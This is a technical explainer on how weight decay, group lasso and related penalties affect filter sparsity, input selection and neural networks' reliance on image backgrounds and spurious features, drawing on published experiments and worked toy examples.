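Doubling all the weights of a filter doubles its responses, their mean and their standard deviation, so the normalised channel stays the same. Weight decay can therefore shrink the filter with practically no effect on the loss, and the filter's scale no longer has to balance that of its output weights. The strength of the channel depends instead on the normalisation's scale γ and shift β. If the penalty includes γ and β, they can balance the output weights as the filter's weights did without normalisation. But the next layer usually has its own normalisation step,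 which makes the overall scale of its filters irrelevant too, so the group-lasso equivalence doesn't carry over unchanged.

The length of a filter w affects how fast it learns. Halving w doubles the gradient with respect to w, because the same absolute change is now twice as large relative to w. A step twice as long on a filter half as long turns its direction about four times as far. The effective step size is therefore proportional to the learning rate divided by ‖w‖², and weight decay increases it by shrinking w.

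Too much weight decay makes training unstable when the weights are followed by normalisation. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, show that the curvature of the loss in these weights grows as 1/‖w‖², so shrinking the weights to a tenth of their size multiplies the curvature by 100. Gradient descent tends to become unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, stronger decay produced sudden jumps in the training loss with normalisation but not without it. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 also showed more jumps as decay increased. Varying weight decay in such a network therefore also varies the effective step size, which makes it harder to attribute a change in background reliance to simpler weights.

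### L2 and decoupled decay under Adam

The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient steps, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. An L2 penalty adds λw to the gradient before this division. Decoupled weight decay leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks every weight by the same fraction after the step.

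Suppose two weights both equal 0.1, λ is 0.0001 and Adam's learning rate is 0.001. An L2 penalty adds 0.00001 to each gradient. If the first weight's loss gradients are typically 0.01, Adam divides the penalty term by roughly that size, so the penalty shrinks the weight by about 0.000001 per step on average. If the second weight gets no gradient from the loss, Adam divides the penalty term by roughly its own size, so the weight initially shrinks by about 0.001 per step, a thousand times as much. Decoupled decay with the same λ would shrink both by 0.00001 per step. An L2 penalty under Adam therefore shrinks rarely used weights much faster than frequently used ones. For a weight with no loss gradient, it initially subtracts a nearly fixed amount per step, as an L1 penalty does under plain gradient descent.

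### Filters that go silent

In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) showed how strong this effect can be. They trained a network with seven convolutional layers, 1,856 filters, batch normalisation and ReLU on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They varied the optimiser and the penalty and averaged the results over three runs. They counted a filter as silent if its response stayed below 10⁻¹² on every training image or, alternatively, if the absolute value of its scale γ was below 0.001. Setting the silent filters to exactly zero did not affect the test error.

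The table gives the percentage of filters that are silent by the second criterion and the percentage test error. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, here with momentum.

| Optimiser and penalty | λ | Silent, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10 | Silent, CIFAR-100 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, none | 0 | 0 | 11.3 | 0 | 40.1 |
| SGD, L2 | 0.0001 | 0 | 11.8 | 0 | 37.4 |
| SGD, L2 | 0.001 | 27 | 21.8 | 23 | 47.1 |
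| Adam, none | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 0 | 40.3 |
| Adam, decoupled decay | 0.0001 | 40 | 11.2 | 3 | 36.2 |
| Adam, L2 | 0.0001 | 70 | 10.5 | 47 | 36.6 |

Without a penalty, almost no filters went silent (by the first criterion, 3% did under Adam on CIFAR-10). With an L2 penalty of 0.0001, SGD silenced none and Adam silenced 70% on CIFAR-10, although both minimised the same penalised loss. The group-lasso equivalence concerns the minimum of that loss, so it can't explain this difference, which must depend on the path that training takes.

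Mehta and colleagues also trained VGG-16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, using Adam and an L2 penalty. Depending on the batch size, they could remove 83 to 86% of its filters on CIFAR-10 and 69 to 76% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, however, only 292 of VGG-16's 4,224 filters (about 7%) went silent, and almost none did in the seven-layer network. Cutting the seven-layer network to about a quarter of its width also reduced the share of silent filters on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 23%. The large figures therefore come from networks with much more capacity than their task needs.

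Mehta and colleagues' explanation starts with filters that respond to few images. A filter gets a gradient from the loss only when an image in the batch activates it, while the penalty acts at every step. With a batch size of 40, a filter activated by one image in 1,000 gets a gradient from the loss in only about one batch in 25. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the running estimate of the gradient's size falls during the long gaps, so the penalty has a larger effect on the filter. Networks trained with Adam also tended to have filters in the later layers that respond to fewer images than those in networks trained with SGD, though Mehta and colleagues did not establish why.

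Several of their results support this account:

- Larger batches, which shorten the gaps, left fewer silent filters. On CIFAR-100 the share fell from 57% at a batch size of 20 to 29% at 160.
- AMSGrad, a variant of Adam whose estimate of gradient size does not fall during the gaps, silenced 13% of filters on CIFAR-100 instead of 47%.
- Leaky ReLU, which lets a small gradient through when a unit's total is negative, reduced the share only to 41%. Units that accidentally get stuck below zero are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

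*Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a short follow-up by the same researchers, still calls the mechanism a hypothesis. Xu and colleagues' newer analysis of two-layer networks supports one part of it, proving that a unit which responds to no training input keeps its direction while its strength decays exponentially. This describes how an inactive unit fades, but not why Adam makes so many filters inactive. The results with decoupled decay also limit how far the older figures apply today, since many current training programs use Adam with decoupled decay.

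### Were the silent filters background detectors?

In one experiment, Mehta and colleagues used two sets of about 50,000 grey renderings of objects from 30 classes, such as chairs, boats and guitars. The sets differed only in the background, which was plain in one and made of pieces of Cubist paintings in the other. With the plain background, 70% of filters became inactive, compared with 57% with the paintings.

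Mehta and colleagues ran this test to see how task difficulty affects the number of silent filters. The paintings were an irrelevant feature if they were unrelated to the classes, and adding them left more filters active. The additional filters may have responded to the paintings or helped separate the objects from the clutter. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measured how many images activated each filter, but not whether the object or the background did so. The researchers also didn't replace the backgrounds at test time, so their results give no direct evidence about background invariance.

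Under the mechanism that Mehta and colleagues propose, rarely used filters would fade first. In the Waterbirds training set, about a quarter of the images have a water background, so a channel that detects water would receive frequent gradients, and it would usually help to predict the label. A channel that responds only to the rare waterbirds on land would receive few gradients. Weight decay under Adam would therefore be more likely to silence the channel for waterbirds on land than the channel for water, which would make the network rely more on the background. This is an inference from the mechanism, and Mehta and colleagues did not test it in their experiments.

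## Group lasso and the choice of group: input pixels, filters or channels

Group lasso is designed to remove whole groups of weights, whereas weight decay removes whole channels only as a side effect of the way weights multiply each other. Whoever trains the network chooses the groups, so the same penalty can delete input pixels in one network and filters in another. However, no choice of groups lets a convolutional network delete the background itself.

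### Three ways to group the weights

In a dense layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel. Let w(j,i) be the weight from pixel i to unit j. If all the weights leaving one pixel form a group, the penalty is

λ · sum over i of √(w(1,i)² + w(2,i)² + …)

When the group of pixel i reaches zero, no unit receives anything from that pixel, so it cannot affect the answer.

In a convolutional layer, let W(n,c,r,s) be the weight of filter n for input channel c, at row r and column s of the filter. Treating each filter as a group gives

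λ · sum over n of √(sum over c, r and s of W(n,c,r,s)²)

and grouping all the weights that read the same input channel gives

λ · sum over c of √(sum over n, r and s of W(n,c,r,s)²)

Setting a filter group to zero removes the channel that the filter produces, while setting a channel group to zero stops the layer from using one of its input channels. *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2016) applies both penalties together, because once a filter is zero, the weights that read its channel in the next layer have no effect.

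Larger groups need higher thresholds, so Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues (2016), in *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the length of each group by the square root of the number of weights in it. In the idealised layer from earlier, with 10,000 training images, chance correlations give each weight of an irrelevant pixel a typical size of 0.01. A group of 300 such weights has a length of about 0.01 × √300, or 0.17, so it needs a threshold about √300, or 17, times as high as a single weight does.

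The table gives the number of groups in a dense first layer and a convolutional first layer. The dense layer connects the 784 pixels of a grey image to 300 units and has 235,200 weights. The convolutional layer has 64 filters, each 3 by 3 across three colour channels, for a total of 1,728 weights.

| Layer | What forms a group | Groups | Weights in each | Effect of a zero group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
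| Dense | Weights leaving one pixel | 784 | 300 | One pixel has no effect |
| Dense | Weights entering one unit | 300 | 784 | One unit becomes constant |
| Convolutional | One filter | 64 | 27 | One output channel becomes constant |
| Convolutional | Weights reading one colour | 3 | 576 | One colour has no effect |
| Convolutional | One position in the filter, for one colour | 27 | 64 | All filters change shape |

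### No weight belongs to a background location

The convolutional layer applies the same 1,728 weights across all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph. If the photograph shows a duck on a lake, a given weight multiplies a lake pixel at one position and a duck pixel at another. Group lasso on these weights therefore cannot delete a fixed region of the image, such as the top left corner, however the weights are grouped.

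Grouping by position in the filter is no exception, because its 27 groups refer to places relative to the centre of the filter, such as "one pixel up and one to the left, in red". Deleting such a group changes what the filters detect everywhere in the image, on both the duck and the lake.

A dense layer does have a group for each pixel, but deleting the group deletes that pixel from every image. If an object of 10 by 10 pixels is equally likely to appear at any of the 361 possible positions in a 28 by 28 image, it covers a given pixel near the centre in 100 of them. Deleting that pixel therefore removes part of the object in about 28% of images, even though the pixel usually shows background. Only pixels near the edge rarely show the object. Deleting a fixed set of pixels can therefore separate object from background only if the object stays in roughly the same place.

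### Removing pixels and units from dense networks

Handwritten digits nearly meet this condition. Each of the 70,000 greyscale images in MNIST is 28 by 28 pixels and shows a digit near the centre of a blank background.

Scardapane and colleagues trained dense networks with 800 hidden units in three layers on these images. They used a sparse group lasso, which combines a group lasso penalty with an L1 penalty. The weights leaving each pixel or hidden unit formed one group. They compared this penalty with plain L1 and L2 penalties, all with λ = 0.0001. The table gives averages over 25 runs.

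| Penalty | Pixels kept, of 784 | Hidden units kept, of 800 | Zero weights in first layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 676 | 655 | 60% | 98% |
| L1 | 658 | 243 | 91% | 97% |
| Sparse group lasso | 582 | 146 | 96% | 97% |

L1 set 91% of the first layer's weights to zero, but 84% of the pixels kept at least one connection, so the share of zero weights is a poor measure of how many inputs have been removed. Sparse group lasso produced only slightly more zero weights but removed 202 pixels instead of 126, because it drives all of a pixel's weights to zero together.

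The removed pixels lay in the blank margins. On a smaller set of 8-by-8-pixel digits, group lasso also removed the outermost columns on the left and right, where the digits rarely reach. It removed almost no inputs when most of them carried information, keeping an average of 47.4 of 48 measurements from an electric motor and 52.7 of 54 measurements describing forest land.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with a dense network of 500 and 300 hidden units. Group lasso disconnected 315 of the 784 input pixels (40%), mostly at the border, while the error fell from 1.43% to 1.34%. A stronger penalty left 434 pixels connected and kept less than a third of the hidden units, with an error of 1.53%.

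Removing the blank margin gives limited background invariance. A pixel that is zero in every training image contributes no gradient to its weights, so without a penalty they keep their random starting values, and a stain in the margin of a test image could change the prediction. All three penalties shrink these weights, which may be why even the L2 network dropped 108 pixels. Scardapane and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps and counted weights below a cut-off as zero. But the margin carries no information in training, whereas the lakes and forests of Waterbirds vary from image to image and predict the label.

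### Removing filters and channels

Wen and colleagues developed their method to speed up networks. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, L1 could set more than 95% of a layer's weights to zero with little or no gain in speed, because the remaining weights were scattered. Removing whole filters leaves a smaller ordinary layer, which standard software can run faster.

They first applied filter and channel groups to LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The original network had 20 filters in its first layer and 50 in its second, with an error of 0.9%. Group lasso reduced these to 5 and 19 filters with an error of 0.8%, and a stronger penalty reduced them to 3 and 12 with an error of 1.0%. The remaining first-layer filters responded to pen strokes.

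They also grouped the weights by position in the filter. This reduced LeNet's first filters from 25 positions to 7, which fit in a 2-by-4 rectangle, and the error was again 1.0%. The network still applied these smaller filters across the whole image, including the margins that the dense network had disconnected.

The savings were smaller on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. A network with three convolutional layers had an error of 17.9%. Group lasso, with groups for filters and filter positions, set half of the filters in the first layer, 28% in the second and almost none in the third to zero without changing the error. With a weaker penalty, 31% of the first layer's filters became zero and the error fell to 16.9%. Four of the 32 filters in the first layer were zero even without group lasso, so the original network was wider than it needed to be.

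A group can even be an entire layer. Wen and colleagues removed layers from a ResNet this way. This works because a ResNet's shortcuts carry the channels past a missing layer. In a network without shortcuts, a layer of zeros would stop any signal from getting through.

### Network slimming and its successors

Network slimming, another older method, penalises a single number per channel, the scale γ from batch normalisation. A channel whose γ is zero becomes constant. The method adds

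λ · sum over channels of |γ|

to the loss and, after training, removes the channels whose scales are close to zero. Since each channel has one scale, an L1 penalty on the scales selects whole channels without any need for groups.

*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He and Xiao, 2023) surveys several attempts to improve on the L1 penalty on channel scales. L1 pulls all the scales towards zero, including those of useful channels, so polarization regularization adds a term that pushes the scales away from their mean, leaving some near zero and others large. Another method also considers the shift β, because a channel with a sufficiently negative β gives zero after the ReLU even if its scale is not small.

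The survey also notes that a filter whose weights are all zero can still produce a non-zero output through its bias and the mean and variance used in batch normalisation. *Only Train Once*, a method in the survey, therefore puts all the parameters that could keep a channel non-zero into the same group. The remaining output matters little for background shift, because it is constant and cannot depend on the background. But deleting the filter also removes that output, which can change how the rest of the network behaves.

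If a penalty covers only one layer or one set of scales, rescaling can also shrink the penalised values and enlarge later weights without changing the network's output. *GRIP2* (Zou and Tian, 2026) describes this problem for groups of first-layer weights, whose norms then no longer show which inputs matter. It adds an L2 penalty on the later layers to prevent this.

*Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (Kolb, Frost and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent alternative that builds the rescaling into the method. Each group of weights is written as a vector ω multiplied by one or more numbers, called gates, and weight decay is applied to all of them. With one gate g, the weights are gω and the penalty is ½λ(‖ω‖² + g²). This amounts to the group lasso penalty, by the same balancing argument as for two weights in a row. Kolb and colleagues prove that the gated problem has the same local minima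 as the group lasso problem, so ordinary gradient steps can approach a sparse solution smoothly instead of jumping back and forth around zero.

With three gates, the penalty becomes λ times the square root of the group's Euclidean length, which shrinks short groups more strongly than long ones. Kolb and colleagues compared such gates with network slimming and with group lasso followed by pruning, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on small photographs. When the same share of filters was removed, the gated networks were more accurate, and those with two or three gates did better than those with one. The comparison measured accuracy on ordinary test images and the amount of computation, but did not test whether the networks relied less on backgrounds.

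### Input selection in current work

LassoNet, a method from 2021 that newer work still uses for comparison, selects inputs in dense networks. It adds a direct linear connection from each input to the output, alongside the usual hidden layers. If θⱼ is the list of direct weights from input j, LassoNet minimises

loss + λ · sum over j of ‖θⱼ‖

and requires every first-layer weight from input j to be at most M‖θⱼ‖ in absolute value, where M is a fixed number. When group lasso sets θⱼ to zero, this limit forces all the other weights from input j to zero as well, so the input disappears from the whole network.

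Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, tested whether training on slightly altered examples helps LassoNet select better input features. For each training example, they compute the small change to the input that increases the loss fastest, then train on a mixture of the original and the altered example. They hope the network will drop features that stop being useful when slightly altered. With 50 of MNIST's 784 pixels, the original LassoNet reached 88.5% accuracy and the new variant 89.4%. Both are far below the 97 to 98% that dense networks reached using most of the pixels.

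They also used ColoredMNIST, where colour predicts the label in training but becomes unreliable at test time. Both methods removed about 97% of the inputs, but accuracy still fell from 84.6% to 47.3% for LassoNet and from 85.5% to 51.7% for the variant. The 4.4-point difference between the methods under shift is about as large as LassoNet's standard deviation across runs (4.9 points).

Unlike a background, the colour in the usual version of ColoredMNIST is part of the digit itself, so the inputs that reveal the digit's shape also reveal its colour. Selecting inputs can therefore hardly remove the colour and keep the shape. Even so, the result shows that a network can lose nearly all its inputs and still depend heavily on a spurious feature.

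The selected inputs also varied from run to run. On average, the inputs common to two LassoNet runs made up 46% of all the inputs that either run had selected, and 52% for the adversarial variant. Correlated inputs cause this kind of instability in a single layer. Zou and Tian respond by repeatedly changing the strength and shape of the penalty during training and averaging the lengths of each input's group. They tested this on tables of measurements, including genetic data on drug resistance in HIV, where each column has a fixed meaning, unlike a pixel position in ordinary photographs.

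### Masking high-resolution faces

To select pixels for a deep convolutional network, one has to add weights that belong to individual pixels. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) multiplied photographs of 530 celebrities by a mask before passing them to the network. The mask has one weight for each colour channel of each pixel, and the three weights for a pixel form a group, which gives 50,176 groups.

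They learned the mask in two stages. First, they trained the network and mask jointly, penalising the mask's overall size, which gave each pixel a provisional strength. Then they trained again with a group lasso, dividing each pixel's penalty by its provisional strength so that weaker pixels were pushed harder towards zero. During this stage, they also set a pixel to zero whenever the length of its group fell below a cut-off. Finally, they set all surviving mask entries to one and trained a new network on the masked photographs.

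For ResNet-152, the mask deleted 97.8% of the pixels, leaving about 1,100, and test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.0%. For the smaller ResNet-18, it deleted 97.2%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.2%.

The experiment tested whether hiding most of the pixels in the training images would protect faces from reconstruction, as it should if attackers succeed because the network has absorbed too much of those images. Masking gave little protection. A separate classifier recognised the right person in 59.2% of the reconstructions from the masked ResNet-152, compared with 63.4% for a network trained on whole photographs but stopped early, at an accuracy of 91.7%.

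Torp and colleagues did not test background shift, and the share of deleted pixels is weak evidence of how the network would handle it. A face normally fills much more than 2% of a portrait, so most of the deleted pixels could not have been mere background. The network can manage with a small sample of pixels because neighbouring ones carry similar information, and this applies to a lake as well as a face. If a similar mask for Waterbirds left 1,100 pixels and only a quarter of them usually showed the background, the network would still have about 275 samples of the background's colour, probably enough to tell water from forest.

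The method also depends on the position of the face. Torp and colleagues switched off random cropping and flipping while learning the mask, because both would have moved the contents of deleted pixels into areas the mask leaves open. Eyes and mouths tend to appear in similar places in portraits, but the position of wild birds varies between photographs much as it would under random cropping.

### From a removed channel to a removed background

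Convolutional networks have no weights for specific locations, so removing the background means removing the channels that detect it. This leaves information about the object intact only if each channel responds either to objects or to backgrounds. In a photo of a bird on a lake, a channel that detects ripples may respond to both the waves and the plumage. Its average over the image then mixes the two, so deleting it removes information about the bird as well as the lake.

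Removing a mixed channel can even make a network more dependent on the background. As in the earlier toy network, let b be +1 for webbed feet and −1 otherwise, and let v be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose that b always matches the label, that v matches it in 95% of the training images, and that the last layer receives two channels,

h₁ = b + v and h₂ = b − v

Without a penalty, the weights that minimise the squared error are 0.5 and 0.5. The score is then 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ = b, which does not depend on the background.

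The second channel is nonzero only when the background doesn't match the bird, which happens in 5% of the training images. Its average product with the label is 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the first channel. The two channels are uncorrelated, so we can apply the shrinkage rules to each separately, allowing for their different scales. With λ = 0.1, L1 sets the weight of h₂ to zero and the weight of h₁ to 0.47. Group lasso gives the same result, because each channel has only one weight here. Both penalties therefore remove the channel that corrected for the background. The score is now 0.47(b + v), which is zero for a duck in a forest, so the network can no longer classify it.

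An L2 penalty of the same strength would reduce the weight of h₂ to 0.33 and that of h₁ to 0.49. The duck in the forest would get a score of 0.67 and still be classified correctly. The example is artificial, but it requires only that the channels mix object and background, and that the channel that distinguishes them is rarely active because exceptions are rare in the training set. Both conditions can easily hold in practice.

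A channel that responds only to the background may survive too. Group lasso keeps a channel if removing it would increase the training loss by more than it would reduce the penalty. Water predicts the label so well in Waterbirds that a water channel will usually survive unless the bird channels already make it redundant.

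## Backgrounds that are unrelated to the label

If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were unrelated to the label, a channel that detects water would be useless for classification. In practice, networks trained without a penalty only partly discard such channels. Unrelated backgrounds lower accuracy when training images are scarce, even if the test backgrounds resemble the training ones. A network trained on plenty of images can do well on familiar backgrounds and still fail when the backgrounds change.

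### The cost in training images

Ng's theorems suggest that irrelevant inputs make an L2-penalised linear classifier need more training examples. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this is also true of neural networks. The paper distinguishes two kinds of unnecessary input. Task-unrelated inputs, such as the pixels of an irrelevant background, are independent of the inputs that determine the label. Redundant inputs, such as the extra pixels created by enlarging a picture, can be computed from the informative ones.

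To measure data efficiency, they trained the same network on training sets of increasing size and plotted test accuracy against size. They then took the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 means 100% accuracy at every size. A network with accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% after training on 23, 45 and 90 images per class would score about 0.32. Where the sizes spanned several orders of magnitude, they used a logarithmic scale for size, so that going from 1 to 10 images counts as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

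The simplest dataset had 30 informative inputs and a label that followed a linear rule. Adding task-unrelated inputs reduced the area for both linear classifiers and small ReLU networks. Redundant inputs did no harm and reduced the effect of the task-unrelated ones. Extra hidden units usually improve a large network's accuracy, so the damage does not come simply from having more weights.

They then surrounded MNIST digits, 28 pixels wide, with random grey pixels, in images up to 200 pixels wide. Data efficiency fell for both dense and convolutional networks, although the convolutional networks always needed far fewer training images. Enlarging the digit within an image of fixed size restored much of the lost efficiency.

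In a more natural version, they pasted digits onto 256-pixel-wide photographs of scenes. The smallest digits covered about 1% of the image. With 20 training images per class, the amount of background considerably affected accuracy. With 1,000 per class, accuracy was almost perfect even for the smallest digits, whether the first layer's filters were 3 or 27 pixels wide. Filter width mattered more in a network variant that averaged each channel over the whole image, as ResNet-50 does. In that variant, the background greatly reduced accuracy for networks with the smallest filters, and networks with the largest filters were the most accurate.

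D'Amario and colleagues also compared how strongly the units responded to the digit and to its surroundings. The units responded more strongly to the digit after training on 1,000 images per class, but there was little difference after training on only 20. So the networks learned to respond less to the background from additional data alone.

For a more realistic test, they trained a ResNet-18 to tell dog breeds apart in the Stanford Dogs dataset, using 23, 45 or 90 images per breed. They prepared five versions of the photographs:

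| Version | Background | Dog | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | As photographed | Lowest |
| 2 | Set to zero | As photographed | Higher than 1 |
| 3 | Set to zero | Centred | About the same as 2 |
| 4 | Set to zero | Centred, scaled to half the image size | About the same as 2 |
| 5 | Cropped away | Enlarged | Highest |

Blanking the background helped, but fixing the dog's position and size as well added almost nothing. D'Amario and colleagues conclude that learning to discard the background takes more images than learning to handle changes in position and scale. The advantage of version 5 is harder to interpret, because cropping also gives the network more pixels of the dog. D'Amario and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that breed and background are practically unrelated in these photographs. If some breeds tend to appear in particular surroundings, part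 of the background is a spurious feature.

Neither the preprint nor the journal version, *The Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Is Degraded by Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (D'Amario, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), reports testing any penalty as a remedy. Both end by proposing methods that favour a sparse set of inputs, such as L1, or a mechanism that concentrates on the object, as the eye's fovea does. An L1 penalty on pixels would face the difficulty described earlier, because no pixel belongs to the background in every photograph.

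### Irrelevant inputs as a hidden L2 penalty

D'Amario and colleagues worked out why irrelevant inputs do harm in linear regression. When there are more weights than training images, many sets of weights can fit the labels exactly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the set with the smallest Euclidean norm. Its predictions depend on the images only through their inner products, which we compute by multiplying two images input by input and adding the results.

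Now add d irrelevant inputs, each an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and variance σ². In the inner product of two different images, the d new terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum of typical size σ²√d. In the inner product of an image with itself, every new term is a square, so they add up to about dσ². If d is much larger than n, we can ignore the cross terms, and the prediction for a new image x becomes approximately

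Y (XᵀX + dσ² I)⁻¹ Xᵀx

Here the columns of X hold the informative inputs of the training images, Y holds their labels, and I is the identity matrix. Regression on the informative inputs alone with an L2 penalty of strength λ gives the same formula, with λ in place of dσ². The irrelevant inputs therefore act like an L2 penalty of strength dσ², which is determined by the dataset.

This λ applies to the total squared error, so we divide it by n to match the average error used earlier. The hidden penalty therefore weakens as the training set grows. With 10,000 irrelevant inputs and σ = 0.1, its strength is 1 for 100 training images and 0.5 for 200. In a small sample, chance correlations among the inputs let the penalty alter the direction of the weights, so it can change the classifier's decisions as well as its confidence.

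Explicit weight decay would strengthen the hidden penalty, because by the same algebra an L2 penalty of strength λ on all the weights adds λ to dσ². Redundant inputs counteract the hidden penalty because they enlarge the informative part of every inner product. If there are 30 informative inputs and half of the 10,000 extra inputs are copies of them, the effective value of dσ² falls from 100 to 0.3.

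A hidden penalty can also reduce test error. D'Amario and colleagues fitted regressions with 10 informative and 500 irrelevant inputs to seven examples. The irrelevant inputs increased the test error when the labels were clean but reduced it when the labels were noisy enough, as an ordinary L2 penalty might. Replacing these inputs with an L2 penalty of strength dσ² gave nearly the same errors, which supports the approximation of irrelevant inputs as an L2 penalty.

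### How a ReLU unit picks up an irrelevant background

In these experiments, the training and test backgrounds came from the same source, and more data largely solved the problem. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where backgrounds differ between the two. It proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn irrelevant background features even with abundant data.

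In their model, every image is a sum of features, each with its own direction m in the input space, at right angles to all the others:

x = sum over core features of y·zⱼ·mⱼ + sum over background features of zⱼ·mⱼ

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In training, each zⱼ is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A core feature changes sign with the label, while a background feature has the same distribution for both classes. At test time, the background values lie between −1 and 0 and the core features keep the same distribution, so a classifier that used only the core features would be unaffected.

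The network's score is a weighted sum of the outputs of many ReLU units, with small output weights fixed at positive or negative values. Training minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − y·score, 0), plus an L2 penalty on the units' input weights. The loss is zero when the score has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

Suppose each image has a core feature, which is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a background feature, which averages 0.5 for both. The average waterbird is then (1, 0.5) and the average landbird is (−1, 0.5). For a unit with a positive output weight, each image that activates the unit and still has a positive loss moves the unit's weights in the direction y·x, the label times the features. An average waterbird adds a multiple of (1, 0.5), and an average landbird adds the same multiple of (1, −0.5). As long as both kinds of bird activate the unit, the background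 parts cancel and only the core weight grows.

But as the core weight grows, the unit's total falls below zero for landbirds, and the ReLU switches it off. Only waterbirds then change its weights, in the direction (1, 0.5), so the background weight grows half as fast as the core weight. Units with a negative output weight respond to landbirds instead, and their weights move towards (−1, 0.5).

Zhang and colleagues call this feature contamination. They prove that, after enough training, a fixed share of the units respond to almost all images of one class and almost none of the other. In these units, the total weight on background features is comparable to the total on core features, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that removing the ReLU prevents contamination. Without it, every image affects every unit, so the background contributions cancel and the background weights stay close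 to their small random starting values.

### Why weight decay leaves it in place

In the example, the loss builds up a unit's core and background weights in a ratio of 2 to 1. Weight decay shrinks both in proportion, so it does not change that ratio. Because of the ReLU, the loss pushes steadily on the background weight, whereas in the earlier one-layer model it had no average effect on the weight of an irrelevant input, and a penalty had only chance correlations to overcome.

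An L1 penalty might do better in this example. If it were stronger than the pull on the background weight but weaker than the pull on the core weight, it could hold the background weight at zero while the core weight grows. This would require the background feature to correspond to a single weight, but a real lake affects many pixels and filters. Zhang and colleagues did not test L1.

The theorem also covers only weak weight decay. It limits λ to the order of the number of features divided by m^1.01, where m is the number of units, so the decay is negligible compared with the effect of the loss. The output weights are fixed, which prevents the balancing that makes weight decay act as a group lasso. Even if that balancing occurred, removing whole units would not separate the features, because each contaminated unit contains both.

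### What happens when the background changes

Suppose training ends with two units with weights (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4), and the score is the first unit's output minus the second's. A waterbird on a familiar background, (1, 0.5), scores 1. On a changed background, (1, −0.5), its score falls to 0.6, but it is still classified correctly.

A less distinct waterbird, with a core strength of 0.2, scores 0.32 on the familiar background. The changed background makes the total negative for the unit that carried the evidence about the bird. The other unit's total is also negative, so neither responds and the score is zero.

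Zhang and colleagues prove that the average hinge loss approaches zero on the training distribution but stays substantial after the shift. The loss after the shift does not determine the error rate, because a correct answer with a score of 0.6 still has a hinge loss of 0.4.

The proof depends on several further assumptions. The input space must have many more dimensions than there are features, and training must use large batches of new images throughout. The background values must also be positive on average in training. In the example above, if the background averaged zero, training would not consistently push the unit's weight on it in one direction, as long as the core feature alone determined when the unit was active. The proof also assumes that the backgrounds reverse sign at test time, which is a severe and systematic change.

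Simulations suggest that contamination can occur without all of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues first trained 256 units on 32 core and 32 background features, with λ = 0.001. The training loss soon approached zero while the loss on shifted data stayed high, whereas a linear network had a low loss on both. In further runs, they used a non-linear rule for the label, trained both layers with bias terms, and replaced SGD with AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. Contamination appeared with ReLU and three other activation functions. They did not vary the strength of the decay, so we can't tell from these runs whether stronger decay would have helped.

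### Evidence from image classifiers

The evidence from real images is less direct. Zhang and colleagues added a brick-red border to CIFAR-10 photographs of every class and trained a ResNet-32 on them. They then visualised what the filters in a late layer responded to. The colours in these visualisations differed clearly from those for a network trained on the original photographs. The border therefore affected the learned features, although it carried no information about the label. They did not measure accuracy with a different border.

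Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a network can become robust by copying another network. CLIP is a family of image encoders that were trained on captioned pictures and lose unusually little accuracy on unfamiliar images. They trained new networks of the same design on ImageNet to reproduce CLIP's final-layer features, then fitted a linear classifier to the features of each network. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and the average over five test sets that differ from ImageNet in style, lighting, location or background.

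| Network | CLIP, ImageNet | Copy, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted | Copy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 45.3 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-50x4 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 51.5 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |

The four ResNet copies nearly matched CLIP on ImageNet but were 8 to 12 points worse on the shifted images. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this gap, because they should affect CLIP and its copies similarly. This argument is not conclusive, because the copies were trained only on ImageNet photographs and could have learned to predict CLIP's features partly from backgrounds that occur with those features in ImageNet. All four copies were trained with decoupled weight decay and the gap remained, but there was no comparison without weight decay.

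Contamination requires units that respond to only some classes. The trained copies have such units, but the later blocks of ResNet-50 and every block of ViT-B/16 already had them before training.

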